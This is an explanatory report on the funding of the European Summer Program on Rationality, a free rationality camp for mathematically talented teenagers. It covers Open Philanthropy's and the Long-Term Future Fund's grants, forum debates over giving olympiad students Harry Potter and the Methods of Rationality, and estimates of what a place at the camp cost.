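# Who funded the European Summer Program on Rationality, and was it good value?

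## The camp and its grants from Open Philanthropy

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a free, ten-day residential summer camp for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19 from any country. FABRIC, a nonprofit based in Prague, runs the camp in England, usually with around 30 students and a dozen staff. From the pilot in 2016 until 2024, the camp's main known funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune.

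"Rationality" here means practical skill at reasoning and making decisions. ESPR's *FAQ* lists sessions on information theory, cryptography, game theory, judgment under uncertainty, communication and AI. An earlier call for applicants, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, also lists mathematical logic, cognitive science and AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. Students also design and run sessions, which one year led to an online talk by Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur. Students pay nothing for tuition, meals or lodging, and travel scholarships are available.

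The organisers modelled the camp on the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week American program for high-school students, many of them high scorers in national or international mathematics competitions. In 2016 SPARC was three years old and had no full-time staff, and nearly all the people who ran it were volunteers. Its finances went through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that runs workshops on avoiding known cognitive biases and forming better mental habits. That summer CFAR ran an eight-day pilot in Europe called EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy funded the pilot, which was planned for 10 instructors and roughly 20 students.

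The pilot became ESPR, which met in the UK in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 Jan Kulveit took over as director and moved the operation out of CFAR and into a new legal entity in Prague. According to the *FAQs* of a sister camp, PAIR (the Program on AI and Reasoning), "increased resources" have let the team run several camps a year since 2022, and in 2023 it put them all under the FABRIC name. PAIR began that summer. An Asian camp (ASPR) followed in Taiwan, along with a travelling one (WARP) that FABRIC shares with SPARC. FABRIC is ESPR's old team under a new name, as the organisers said in *ASPR & WARP*, their call for applicants to the early 2024 camps.

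Open Philanthropy's reason for funding the camp comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and time. Many of the movement's donors are longtermists. They think the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, so one of the best uses of a donation is to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would cut that future short, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. A summer camp serves that aim only indirectly. Donors pay to introduce very able young people to these problems and hope that some of them will later work on them.

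### The grants

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported ESPR and FABRIC seven times. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) calls Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funder.

| Date | Amount | Paid to | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | $120,000, inside a grant of $1,035,000 | CFAR | The EuroSPARC pilot |
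| May 2017 | $340,000 over two years | CFAR | ESPR, then a two-week camp for about 40 students |
| July 2019 | $510,000 over two years | ESPR | General support |
| May 2022 | $4,715,000 | ESPR | General support, including summer programs and an alumni residency in London |
| 2023 or early 2024 | $500,000 over two years | FABRIC | Free camps for talented young people |
| February 2024 | $1,436,000 over two years | FABRIC | General support |
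| Later in 2024 | $582,000 | FABRIC | An "exit grant" for about one year of operations |

Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* gives the 2016 date, and Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017) gives the 2017 date. The date of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant is an inference. The recipient did not use the name FABRIC before 2023, and when Open Philanthropy made its last grant, it dated its previous support to February 2024.

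The seven grants total $8,203,000, and the 2022 grant makes up 57% of that. The total covers other programs as well as ESPR. Only the first three grants, $970,000 together, went to an operation whose one regular camp was ESPR. In 2022 Open Philanthropy was already funding "summer programs" in the plural and the London residency, and it published no split between them. Its February 2024 grant likewise supported everything FABRIC did. The grant descriptions therefore leave open how much of the remaining $7.2 million or so went to ESPR, and any estimate of the cost of a place at the camp has to allow for that uncertainty.

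Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support* (2024) describes the last grant, of $582,000, as approximately one year of operating money for the organisation, which ran four camps in 2024. The 2022 grant was eight times as large. Open Philanthropy did not say how long that grant should last, but it made further grants to the same team within two years, so the money was probably not meant to last eight years. Much of it presumably went to the residency and the expansion to several camps a year.

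The total also leaves out what Open Philanthropy gave to SPARC, which it funded separately, starting with $304,000 in May 2016.

### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning at length only once, in 2016, and that explanation was mostly about a $1,035,000 grant to CFAR. CFAR was to spend $915,000 of it on its workshops and on improving how the organisation was run. Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for scientific research, was the primary investigator. Someone else wrote the public summary, and CFAR's staff reviewed it before publication.

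Open Philanthropy funded CFAR mainly because it believed that CFAR's workshops introduced people to the effective altruism community or tied them more closely to it, and that CFAR had already had some success in finding and developing talented people for work on the risks of advanced AI. It wanted more of this work, which it called "pipeline-building", and gave three cases in which it thought CFAR had plausibly made a difference. CFAR's workshops seemed to have played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. A CFAR summer program had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, recruit researchers. The founder of Wave, a company that lowers the fees on money sent abroad, credited CFAR with some influence on the company's success.

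All of this evidence concerns adults, or at least people close to choosing a job, and none comes from a camp for sixteen-year-olds, whose careers are years further off. One of the three cases had also weakened by the time the summary came out, because Open Philanthropy had completed an evaluation of MIRI and now had a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of recruiting for it, though it remained quite unsure.

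Open Philanthropy was unusually frank for a funder about its doubts. It judged CFAR's management and operations to be "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees" and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning. It still made the grant because it shared CFAR's values and aims, and because a lack of money seemed to be one cause of the poor management and operations, so a grant might help improve them.

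There was much less about EuroSPARC itself. Open Philanthropy set out the budget, which covered program and travel costs, pay for the instructors, and a margin for surprises or for CFAR's general use. It believed the camp "would be unlikely to go ahead this year without our support". That matters for judging the grant's value, because money that merely replaces another donor's money achieves little. But the claim covers a single summer, and Open Philanthropy seems to have formed this view in talks with CFAR's director, Anna Salamon, and other contacts in the movement. An applicant has an obvious interest in saying that a project depends on the grant. There was some outside support for the claim, since CFAR's fundraiser the previous winter had gone badly and left it with very small reserves.

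Open Philanthropy's grant to SPARC two months earlier shows more of its thinking about teenagers. In *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), it conceded that it could hardly assess the camp's effects, because the camp was young and its students were still at school. It relied instead on its high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the evident talent of the students. It hoped that SPARC would widen the horizons of a few people with extremely high potential, and it was especially interested in whether they would become more aware of effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. Such a grant can be reasonable even when most students go on to do what they would have done anyway, because a single success could be worth a great deal, but it is very hard to check afterwards whether it worked.

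The EuroSPARC pilot was shorter than SPARC but more expensive. It had $120,000 and paid its instructors, while SPARC's 2015 budget was about $90,000 and its instructors mostly worked for free.

The explanation in May 2017 was shorter, at one paragraph. Open Philanthropy expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", and thought that this might lead them to do more good. It did not report how the pilot had gone, although it had listed questions about the pilot to follow up on.

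Claire Zabel investigated the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy described the camp, said it had recently become independent of CFAR, and listed the grant under the focus area of growing the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. For the $4,715,000 grant in 2022, it gave a description, the plan for a London residency and the same focus area. Good Ventures listed the 2022 grant under growing and empowering the effective altruism community. Under either wording, the purpose is to bring people into a particular line of work rather than to improve mathematics teaching.

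FABRIC describes the camp differently to students. In its current FAQ, it writes about better thinking "and how that translates into better doing", and does not mention effective altruism. The two descriptions can both be accurate, since a funder can value a camp for effects that the organisers treat as one possible result among many. The organisers say their alumni do things as varied as AI research, composing music and founding startups. Still, anyone who judges the camp by the funder's aims is looking for results that the organisers do not promise to applicants.

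Open Philanthropy did write more generally about programs for promising young people. It said it looked for people suited to building aptitudes that could do much to reduce catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future, such as research, organisation-building and communication. It hoped they would go on to work in AI alignment, biosecurity or national security, or write about these subjects. Presumably it made the ESPR grants for the same reasons, but it did not explain there why this camp deserved $4.7 million in 2022 when $510,000 granted in 2019 had covered two years.

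Short explanations of large grants were normal for Open Philanthropy by then, and at least one donor objected. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants...*, counted the paragraphs in the write-up of the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 grant areas, leaving out routine lines such as the investigator's name. The grants averaged $14.2 million. The write-ups averaged 2.5 paragraphs, and 23 of the 30 had only one. Grilo suggested fuller write-ups for grants of $1 million or more. Two grants in the table, those of May 2022 and February 2024, are that large, and each has a one-paragraph write-up, counted the same way. The longest write-up is for the smallest of the seven grants, the $120,000 for EuroSPARC.

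The most popular reply to Grilo came from a commenter called MathiasKB, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them pretty good. According to MathiasKB, the analyses stay private because readers would treat every error as proof of incompetence. Others pointed to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed spreadsheets and keeps its good reputation despite plenty of criticism of them. A grantmaker at EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, objected that an organisation making hundreds of small grants a year cannot write pages about each. This is a fair defence of EA Funds, but a weak one for an organisation with about 120 staff making a grant of several million dollars. Commenters also suggested options that would take less work, such as publishing parts of the grantee's application.

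Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in that thread. The closest thing to an answer that others there could offer was a 2016 post on openness by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

MathiasKB's point deserves some weight for ESPR. A one-paragraph write-up isn't evidence that the funder gave a grant little thought, and Zabel or a colleague may well have examined the camp's results closely before the grants of 2019 and 2022. But any such analysis stayed private, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the camp was good value. They can see from the repeated grants that a well-informed funder kept choosing to pay, but can learn little about why.

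### The end of that funding, and who pays now

The 2024 "exit grant" ended the relationship. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. It said that too many areas were stretching its leaders thin, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. SPARC also received an exit grant, of $180,000 in August 2024 (Good Ventures, *SPARC — General Support*, 2024).

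Neither funder published a list of the areas it was leaving, so any explanation of why they dropped these two camps is partly guesswork. In a forum discussion later that year, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the head of Leaf, which also works with teenagers, wrote that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at high-school students or minors. Another participant believed that the funders had come to dislike the "rationalism brand", meaning the movement from which CFAR and its camps grew. Either reason would apply to ESPR, but neither implies that the camp did not work. Open Philanthropy had also committed $1,436,000 to FABRIC only a few months before the announcement, so the funders' exit is weak evidence against the camp's quality.

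FABRIC has continued, apparently on a smaller scale. It lists four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and two (ESPR and PAIR) for 2026. Less funding would explain the decline, but WARP alternates between Europe and the United States, so it might be missing from a list for other reasons.

In its FAQ, ESPR now credits "a generous grant from Carina Initiatives" with keeping the programs free, but doesn't give the amount. Carina says its mission is to build a better system for mathematical talent in the United States, one that sends more children from more communities to the frontiers of science and technology. A funder with this mission can count a student who becomes a good physicist as a success, while a longtermist funder may consider that outcome irrelevant.

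Some money still comes from donors concerned with the long-term future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant recommendations for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $85,000 for FABRIC's general support. Of this, $10,000 was an ordinary grant, awarded before the round ended. Tallinn pledged the other $75,000 as a match, one dollar for each dollar FABRIC raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026. Even if FABRIC claimed the full match, the $85,000 would cover less than two months of spending at the rate Open Philanthropy assumed in its exit grant.

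## What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for around 2019, and the objections

The Long-Term Future Fund did not pay for ESPR in any of its four grant rounds between November 2018 and November 2019. The fund, part of EA Funds, pools donations from people who want to improve humanity's long-term prospects. A small committee of managers chose the projects, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had to approve their recommendations. But the fund did give money to CFAR around the time ESPR left it, and it backed a plan to give maths olympiad students a novel and a leaflet about the camp.

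### What the grant lists show

The Long-Term Future Fund published a full list of grants after each round. The four lists from November 2018 to November 2019 include 54 grants worth about $1.85 million, none to ESPR (Long-Term Future Fund, *November 2018*, 2018; *April 2019*, 2019; *August 2019*, 2019; and a report on the November 2019 round by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, 2019).

| Round | Grants | Total | Closest connection with ESPR |
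|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 5 | $95,500 | $21,000 for Jan Kulveit's AI safety summer school |
| April 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | $150,000 to CFAR |
| August 2019 | 13 | $415,697 | $23,000 to Stag Lynn, who had helped at ESPR |
| November 2019 | 15 | $466,000 | None |

The summer school was separate from ESPR, though the two are easy to confuse because Kulveit became ESPR's director the following year. The school introduced potential researchers to technical problems in AI safety, and the grant paid for its second year. The AI Safety Camp, which received $95,000 over the three rounds of 2019, was also unrelated to ESPR and served people who already wanted to do AI safety research.

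ESPR may be missing from the lists because it never applied, not because the managers thought poorly of it. They mostly chose among projects that applied, and ESPR had two years of support from Open Philanthropy, given in July 2019. Habryka, at least, admired the camp. In the August 2019 report he called ESPR and SPARC "among the most cost-effective ways" to interest excellent people in work on the long-term future. He had compared many such projects, but he made the remark in brackets, in a note about someone else's grant, and gave no costs or alumni numbers to support it.

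The note was about Stag Lynn, a Latvian olympiad medallist who received $23,000 to spend a year building technical skills for AI safety. According to Habryka, Lynn had helped ESPR and SPARC find and select strong participants, and had suggested changes to the curriculum that gave students more chances to think independently. Lynn planned to help at such camps again during the year. The fund did not fund ESPR itself, but it may have supported a little volunteer work there.

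Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended Lynn, shared a home with him and included Habryka's note to make up for the conflict of interest. Zhu described ESPR as a program that "introduces promising high-school students to effective altruism", which is more direct than anything in the camp's FAQ.

### The money for CFAR

The Long-Term Future Fund's largest grant in April 2019 was an unrestricted $150,000 to CFAR. CFAR had housed ESPR until about then, so some of the money could in principle have reached the camp, but no published source shows that any did. In explaining the grant, Habryka discussed CFAR's workshops and its survival as an organisation but didn't mention ESPR. Open Philanthropy was paying for the camp through separate grants, so CFAR probably had little need to spend its general funds on it.

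Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good. He thought they had spread habits of careful argument among effective altruists, such as "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the underlying point that would change both their minds. He also thought some people already working on catastrophic risks had become better at their jobs after attending, while others had gone from a loose interest in the subject to close ties with the people working on it.

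He was much less sure that this would continue. Founders and other early staff had left, and CFAR seemed to be struggling to attract talented replacements. The remaining staff showed little interest in running more introductory workshops, which he considered one of the best things CFAR did. He also thought the teaching had drifted from truth-seeking towards personal productivity.

CFAR's urgent need for money tipped the decision. It had skipped its fundraiser the previous autumn because it believed it had made significant mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up, and it wanted to investigate before asking for donations. Habryka thought there was a good chance that CFAR would have to lay off many of its staff without a grant. He meant the $150,000 to prevent that until the next round, so most of it presumably went on keeping the organisation running. He also disclosed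 that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, the discussion site where he worked.

Habryka posted the report on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, where Milan Griffes commented to question such a large unrestricted grant to an organisation with these problems. Habryka replied that he was still quite positive about CFAR overall, and that grantmakers should be very hesitant to attach conditions unless they know in detail how an organisation works. That policy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to trace what the money bought.

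In August 2019 the managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR. They withdrew the recommendation after a private donor offered to pay instead, before CEA had finished its checks (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019, forum version). ESPR had left CFAR by then, so this money is even less likely to have reached the camp.

CFAR's application for that second grant had better evidence than most. CFAR reported that 27% of attendees at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI had been to one of its workshops, and it counted 24 graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety, 16 of them at MIRI. These figures don't show how many would have gone into the field anyway, which CFAR estimated in a confidential section. Habryka found the organisation hard to assess from outside, and contrasted it with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bednets and can report how many it has distributed. He relied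 largely on his trust in CFAR's people to make good decisions.

### A novel for olympiad students

The other link to ESPR is through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of about 2,000 pages by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning. Its characters try to understand the world of magic by scientific methods. Mikhail Yagudin, applying with a group called EA Russia, asked for $28,000 to give printed copies to students at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The application described the recipients as winners, but the organisers would give the books to all of the roughly 650 participants. The books would come with a leaflet, which Yagudin first described as an "EA / rationality leaflet" made by CFAR and Habryka later called a pamphlet for SPARC and ESPR.

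The managers recommended the grant in April 2019. A private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided, so the fund spent nothing on them.

Habryka's case for the grant depended on how the book affects readers, whether olympiad students were the right people to receive it, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the plan.

He pointed out that many leading people in his community, including some of the fund's grantees and some of its managers, had found the community through the book or credited the book with much of their approach to working on the long-term future. He also thought the book taught scientific thinking unusually well. Readers watch characters form a hypothesis, test it and drop it when it fails. Real findings about biases and probability shape the plot, and an attentive reader can work out the mysteries before the end.

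This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Habryka counted readers who had joined his community without saying how many of the book's hundreds of thousands of readers had finished it and carried on as before. Those who joined had also chosen to read a very long novel, unlike students who get four hardcover volumes as a prize, and may have been likely to join anyway.

Habryka justified the choice of students by arguing that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and, more weakly, for conscientiousness and creativity. The students are also young enough that they haven't yet settled on a university or a career, so a new idea can still change their direction. He had visited SPARC events and found the students altruistic, ambitious and willing to help one another. Another commenter, Denkenberger, asked why the focus was on mathematics rather than science or engineering. Habryka replied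 that the book would do more good because students it inspired could go on to SPARC or ESPR, while other competitions had less of this kind to offer.

Habryka called the team "the weakest link in the argument". He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that the team was working with SPARC, which gave out such books too, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the novel. He also thought little could go wrong.

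Habryka also wrote that adults who hope to change the course of minors' lives should approach them safely, in a way that is "respectful of their autonomy", and without social pressure that teenagers may not yet know how to handle. He expected the olympiads' organisers to ensure this, since they had long experience of protecting young people. A residential camp has no such intermediary, so the duty Habryka described falls on the camp itself. ESPR's students choose to apply, unlike the olympiad prize-winners, but they then spend ten days with the staff.

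### The objections

Habryka published far more about $28,000 worth of books than Open Philanthropy did about its largest grant to ESPR. The forum post drew 242 comments on this and other grants, and some were so rude that one participant feared they would discourage people from writing such reports. The dispute over the books bears on ESPR only by analogy. Both projects spend longtermist money on mathematically gifted teenagers, but giving someone a novel is a much smaller intervention than a camp, and much cheaper per student.

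The most detailed critic, a commenter called Morgan, saw no evidence that the books were among the best uses of $28,000. They cost about $43 a student, much more than introductions to effective altruism such as *Doing Good Better* or *The Life You Can Save*, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Igor Terzic also thought there were much cheaper ways to reach these students, with material more directly about effective altruism or AI.

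Yagudin replied that $43 was an upper bound. He expected a set of four hardcovers to cost $34 to $40 for the girls' olympiad, and less for the larger printing. More importantly, the organisers he had approached had read this novel, which had helped persuade them to offer it as a prize. He doubted they would give out the alternatives. Habryka added that a good first impression on a top olympiad student was easily worth $50 or more, though he did not explain how he reached that figure. Several people suggested printing only the opening chapters, since the full set might intimidate readers. He thought a small booklet would make a weaker impression and that few students would seek out the rest.

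These replies address the choice of book. They don't show that spending $28,000 on any book for olympiad students does more good than spending it elsewhere, which was Morgan's larger complaint. Habryka answered that complaint with a principle, that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe will work best, even when they can't easily pass on all their evidence, and then explain as much of their reasoning as they can.

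Morgan also doubted that these students needed the lesson, because olympiad winners must be among the best reasoners of their age. Ben Pace, who had helped Habryka write the fund's explanations, disagreed. He said that many of his fellow students at Oxford could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics to a practical problem or say precisely what they had done. Habryka had seen the same gap at SPARC. He added that a few exceptional people produce most intellectual progress, so even a modest improvement in their judgment could be worth a lot. It's plausible that students who excel at competition problems could still improve their judgment in other matters. That doesn't show that a novel would help them do so, and Pace claimed only that it helps some people.

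The defenders objected to the idea, implied by Morgan's list of cheaper books, that the goal should be to bring students into effective altruism. A commenter named Jan argued that nobody should try to persuade olympiad participants to join. Jan wanted them to think better and more independently, and to think about the long term, and said it would be a good result if some decided the movement had major flaws and became its critics. Habryka agreed, and said it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade high-school students to join.

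This standard is attractive, and a camp could adopt it too, but the grant doesn't fully fit it. In his application, Yagudin had presented the books as a way for the effective altruism or rationalist communities to make first contact with about 650 gifted students. Habryka's own evidence for the novel was largely that it had brought people into his community. Presumably both men wanted students to think for themselves and also expected that some of the best would end up working on the problems they cared about. That need not be manipulative if the students know who is behind the gift and why. But the plan was not fully open about this. Yagudin said the team had not approached the organisers as effective altruists because it was concerned about the movement's reputation.

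Terzic also worried about reputation. Another commenter said that some people think the novel is badly written, or find fan fiction off-putting, and might think less of the ideas associated with it. Habryka saw little danger. Many olympiad students already knew the book, and he said that nothing in the package would mention effective altruism explicitly, which is hard to reconcile with Yagudin's first description of the leaflet. He thought that, at worst, some students would come to dislike the novel or CFAR. A commenter called kbog was less worried about the giveaway than about the public explanation of it, and thought the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. A private grant might protect the movement's image, but donors would not know what their money was funding.

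Terzic also thought the grant belonged with the Meta Fund, a sister fund for building up the effective altruism movement. Habryka replied that it's hard to influence the far future directly, so a lot of useful work is introducing people to the subject and building institutions that can act later. He saw an advantage in having two funds consider the same applications, because a single committee would miss good projects.

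Morgan's last objection went beyond the books. Introductory material on effective altruism recommended that newcomers give to EA Funds, yet the funds made speculative grants that newcomers wouldn't expect. Habryka replied that the Long-Term Future Fund already advised donors who preferred established organisations to consider giving elsewhere. He admitted that this was not quite a warning about risk, and offered to propose clearer wording. Morgan's argument was stronger, because donors can reasonably choose to support speculative grants only if they know the fund makes them.

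### The 2021 review

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined how the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out, mostly by searching the web. Of the 23 grants assessed, 11 had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, worth $287,900. Sempere published individual verdicts on only two grants, for Robert Miles's videos about AI safety and for a community centre in Moscow, and kept the rest private because a speculative bad review could hurt someone unfairly.

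Sempere therefore published no verdict on CFAR or the books, but the totals give some clues. The reviewed grants, plus five grants totaling $195,000 that Sempere set aside over a perceived conflict of interest, come to $998,650. That is exactly $28,000 more than the fund paid out in the two rounds, so Sempere probably counted the books as well. Once Miles's $39,000 is subtracted from the most successful category, none of the categories for success or failure is large enough to include CFAR's $150,000. Sempere must have either found very little information about the CFAR grant or set it aside.

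## What a place at the camp cost

A place at ESPR probably cost its donors between $4,000 and $9,000. This estimate divides Open Philanthropy's grants by the number of students, so it measures what the main funder paid rather than what the camp spent. It is most reliable for the first three summers, when the grants went to a single camp.

| Period | Money per year | Students per year | Cost per place |
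|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $120,000 | About 20 (plan) | $6,000 |
| 2017 and 2018 | $170,000 | About 40 (plan) | $4,250 |
| 2017 | $170,000 | 30 to 35 (inferred) | $4,860 to $5,670 |
| 2018 | $170,000 | 20 to 30 (reported) | $5,670 to $8,500 |
| 2018, lower cost figure | $150,000 or more | 20 to 30 (reported) | $5,000 to $7,500 |
| From 2019 | $255,000 | About 30 (usual size) | $8,500 |
| 2024 and 2025, all FABRIC camps | $718,000 | About 105 (assumed) | $6,840 |

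### The first three summers

For the 2016 pilot, $120,000 for a planned 20 students comes to $6,000 each, or $750 a day over eight days. If a tenth of the money went to the margin that Open Philanthropy allowed CFAR, a place cost $5,400. One paid instructor for every two students probably explains much of the price.

The next grant worked out to $170,000 a summer for 2017 and 2018. Open Philanthropy expected about 40 students, or $4,250 per student. The camp now lasted two weeks, so the planned cost per student per day was about $300, less than half the pilot's.

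Fewer students seem to have come. The best clue to 2017 attendance is *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* by Owen Shen, who had been a student at the pilot and then worked on admissions and logistics for the 2017 camp. He estimated that 67% of the students, about 20, benefited, and that 17%, about six, got a lot out of it as an introduction to rationality and effective altruism. Those figures imply 30 to 35 students, at $4,860 to $5,670 per student. He rounded both counts, so attendance could have been slightly outside that range.

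For 2018, Nuño Sempere, who had attended the camp and returned as a junior counsellor, put attendance at 20 to 30 a year in *On an RCT for ESPR*. That raises the cost of a place to between $5,670 and $8,500. *Power calculations*, a companion piece, puts the camp's costs at "upward of" $150,000 a year, or at least $5,000 to $7,500 a place. Sempere didn't say where the $150,000 came from, and it may just be a cautious estimate based on the grant.

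The lower end of both ranges is more likely. Sempere was planning a study, and the optimistic case was 30 students, with every participant answering the surveys. This suggests that about 30 students attended and the figure of 20 allowed for some not replying. If the camp took 30 students on a budget for 40, it may also have had money left over, and even $5,670 would then be too high.

### The missing summer

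In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $510,000 over two years, or $255,000 a year. ESPR says it usually takes 30 students, so a place cost $8,500, twice the planned cost for 2017. Some of the increase may have paid for the administration the camp needed after leaving CFAR.

This division assumes a camp every summer, but at least one summer had none. ESPR calls its 2026 camp the ninth. If it had run every year, the 2026 camp would be the tenth counting from 2017, or the eleventh counting from the pilot.

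The missing year was probably 2020, because of the pandemic, though that is an inference. There are signs of a camp in every other summer:

- **2019:** The organisers of another workshop that summer wrote in *Epistea Summer Experiment (ESE)* that some of its activities worked well again at ESPR.
- **2021:** ESPR's staff page lists Stag Lynn as staff from 2017 to 2021. Gavin Leech, now the camp lead, recalled teaching at two maths camps for teenagers that year, but didn't name them (posting as technicalities (2022), in *Gavin's Quick takes*).
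- **2022:** The camp advertised two runs in Oxford.
- **2023:** A notice on the wiki page *European Summer Program on Rationality* offers ten-day workshops in the UK from the ESPR team.
- **2024 to 2026:** FABRIC lists a camp each year.

The official count of camps may be wrong. FABRIC calls both the 2025 and 2026 PAIR camps the "third iteration", and it's unclear whether ESPR's two runs in 2022 count as one camp or two.

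If the 2019 grant of $510,000 paid for only one camp of 30 students, each place cost $17,000. But the camp probably kept what it didn't spend in 2020, and Open Philanthropy's next grant came in May 2022, so the money may have had to cover the camps of both 2019 and 2021. If so, the cost comes back to $8,500 a place, including the cost of keeping the organisation going in 2020, when there was no camp.

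### The 2022 grant and the later camps

The cost of a place can't be calculated from the $4,715,000 grant of 2022, because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the period it covered or how it was split between the camps and the London residency. Dividing the whole grant by about 60 students would give nearly $79,000 a place, which is surely far too high.

Another approach is to average over the organisation's whole life. ESPR's FAQ gives an alumni community of almost 400 people, apparently including the sister camps. Open Philanthropy's seven grants come to about $20,500 per alumnus. Without the 2022 grant the figure is about $8,700, which is probably too low because that grant must have paid for some camps. The higher figure is roughly what the funder spent per alumnus on everything, including the residency, so it is more than a place at a camp cost but fair for judging the whole investment.

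The 2024 grants are easier to convert into a cost per place. In February Open Philanthropy gave FABRIC $1,436,000 over two years, and FABRIC lists seven camps for 2024 and 2025. ESPR and PAIR each take about 30 students. If the other camps were the same size, there were about 210 places, and the grant came to about $6,840 per place. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC rationality camp programs* describes a separate grant of $500,000, which would raise the figure to about $9,200 if it covered the same two years.

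The one-year exit grant of $582,000 suggests a lower cost of $4,850 a place if there were four camps of 30 students, or about $6,470 if there were three. These are averages across all the camps, and a place at ESPR may have cost more or less than one at the camp in Taiwan.

### What these figures leave out

The largest omission is probably unpaid work. Sempere wrote that volunteers mainly ran the camp, with some instructors coming in to teach. According to ESPR's FAQ, instructors give up two whole weeks. For a dozen staff, that is 168 days of work, or 5.6 days per student. If nobody were paid and a day's work were worth $300, a figure chosen only for illustration, the true cost of a place would be almost $1,700 higher. Preparation would add to this. Shen described eight months of it before the 2017 camp, and said that volunteers who took on one task tended to end up with the next one too.

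Other donors may have contributed. SPARC was due to receive about $30,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute in 2016 and 2017, and it expected some money from companies (Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*). An extra $30,000 a year for ESPR would add $1,000 a place at 30 students. Families may have paid for some travel, but probably not much, since PAIR says it can usually cover students' travel in full.

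Other errors make the camp look more expensive than it was. The grants include the margin for CFAR in 2016, the cost of setting up a new organisation, any support for alumni, and money the camp saved for later.

A place at ESPR cost $300 to $850 a day, similar to what CFAR charges adults for its own workshops. Those cost $1,900 to $4,900 for five days, depending on income, or $380 to $980 a day. The price includes room and board and helps pay for about half of CFAR's operating expenses. By this comparison, ESPR doesn't look extravagant for this kind of teaching. But adults who pay for a workshop have at least decided that it's worth the money to them, a decision that students at a free camp don't have to make. SPARC would be a closer comparison, but Open Philanthropy published SPARC's budget without saying how many students attended.

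### The price of a changed career

One way to judge the price against Open Philanthropy's aims is to divide the cost of a place by the share of students who change career because of the camp. The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates of what ESPR achieved.

| Students who change course because of the camp | At $5,000 a place | At $8,500 a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500,000 per changed career | $850,000 |
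| 5% | $100,000 | $170,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $85,000 |

With 30 students a year, 1% of them is about one student every three summers, and 10% is three students every summer. Uncertainty about the price changes the result by less than a factor of two, while uncertainty about the effect could easily change it by a factor of ten. Better financial accounts would therefore help much less than better evidence of how the program affected students.

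Whether even $500,000 is too much depends on what the new career is worth. A donor might gladly pay that to gain an excellent researcher on a neglected problem, but much less to move someone from one useful job to another. Sempere wanted the camp to decide in advance what it would measure and how large an effect would justify the cost. Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants don't include such a threshold.

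There is also a case against using this measure at all. A commenter on Shen's post, who had once helped run Christian holidays for children, argued that students who come to learn to think clearly should get just that, and that making recruitment the real purpose would mean bringing them there "under false pretences". Shen largely agreed, and replied that other staff had resisted pushing an agenda. This objection was about honesty, but it also affects which students to count. If the camp's job is to teach, every student who learned something useful counts. By Shen's estimate, about 20 did in 2017, at a cost of $8,500 each. The cost was about $28,000 for each of the six students who got a lot out of the ideas the funder cared about, and most of those six already knew the ideas.

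### Could something cheaper work?

Sempere asked what the cheapest version of the program that was still cost-effective would be. The camp could record its classes, send them to bright students and answer their questions, or put a course on edX, an online teaching platform. It could also teach in schools and universities, where it wouldn't have to pay for flights, meals or classrooms.

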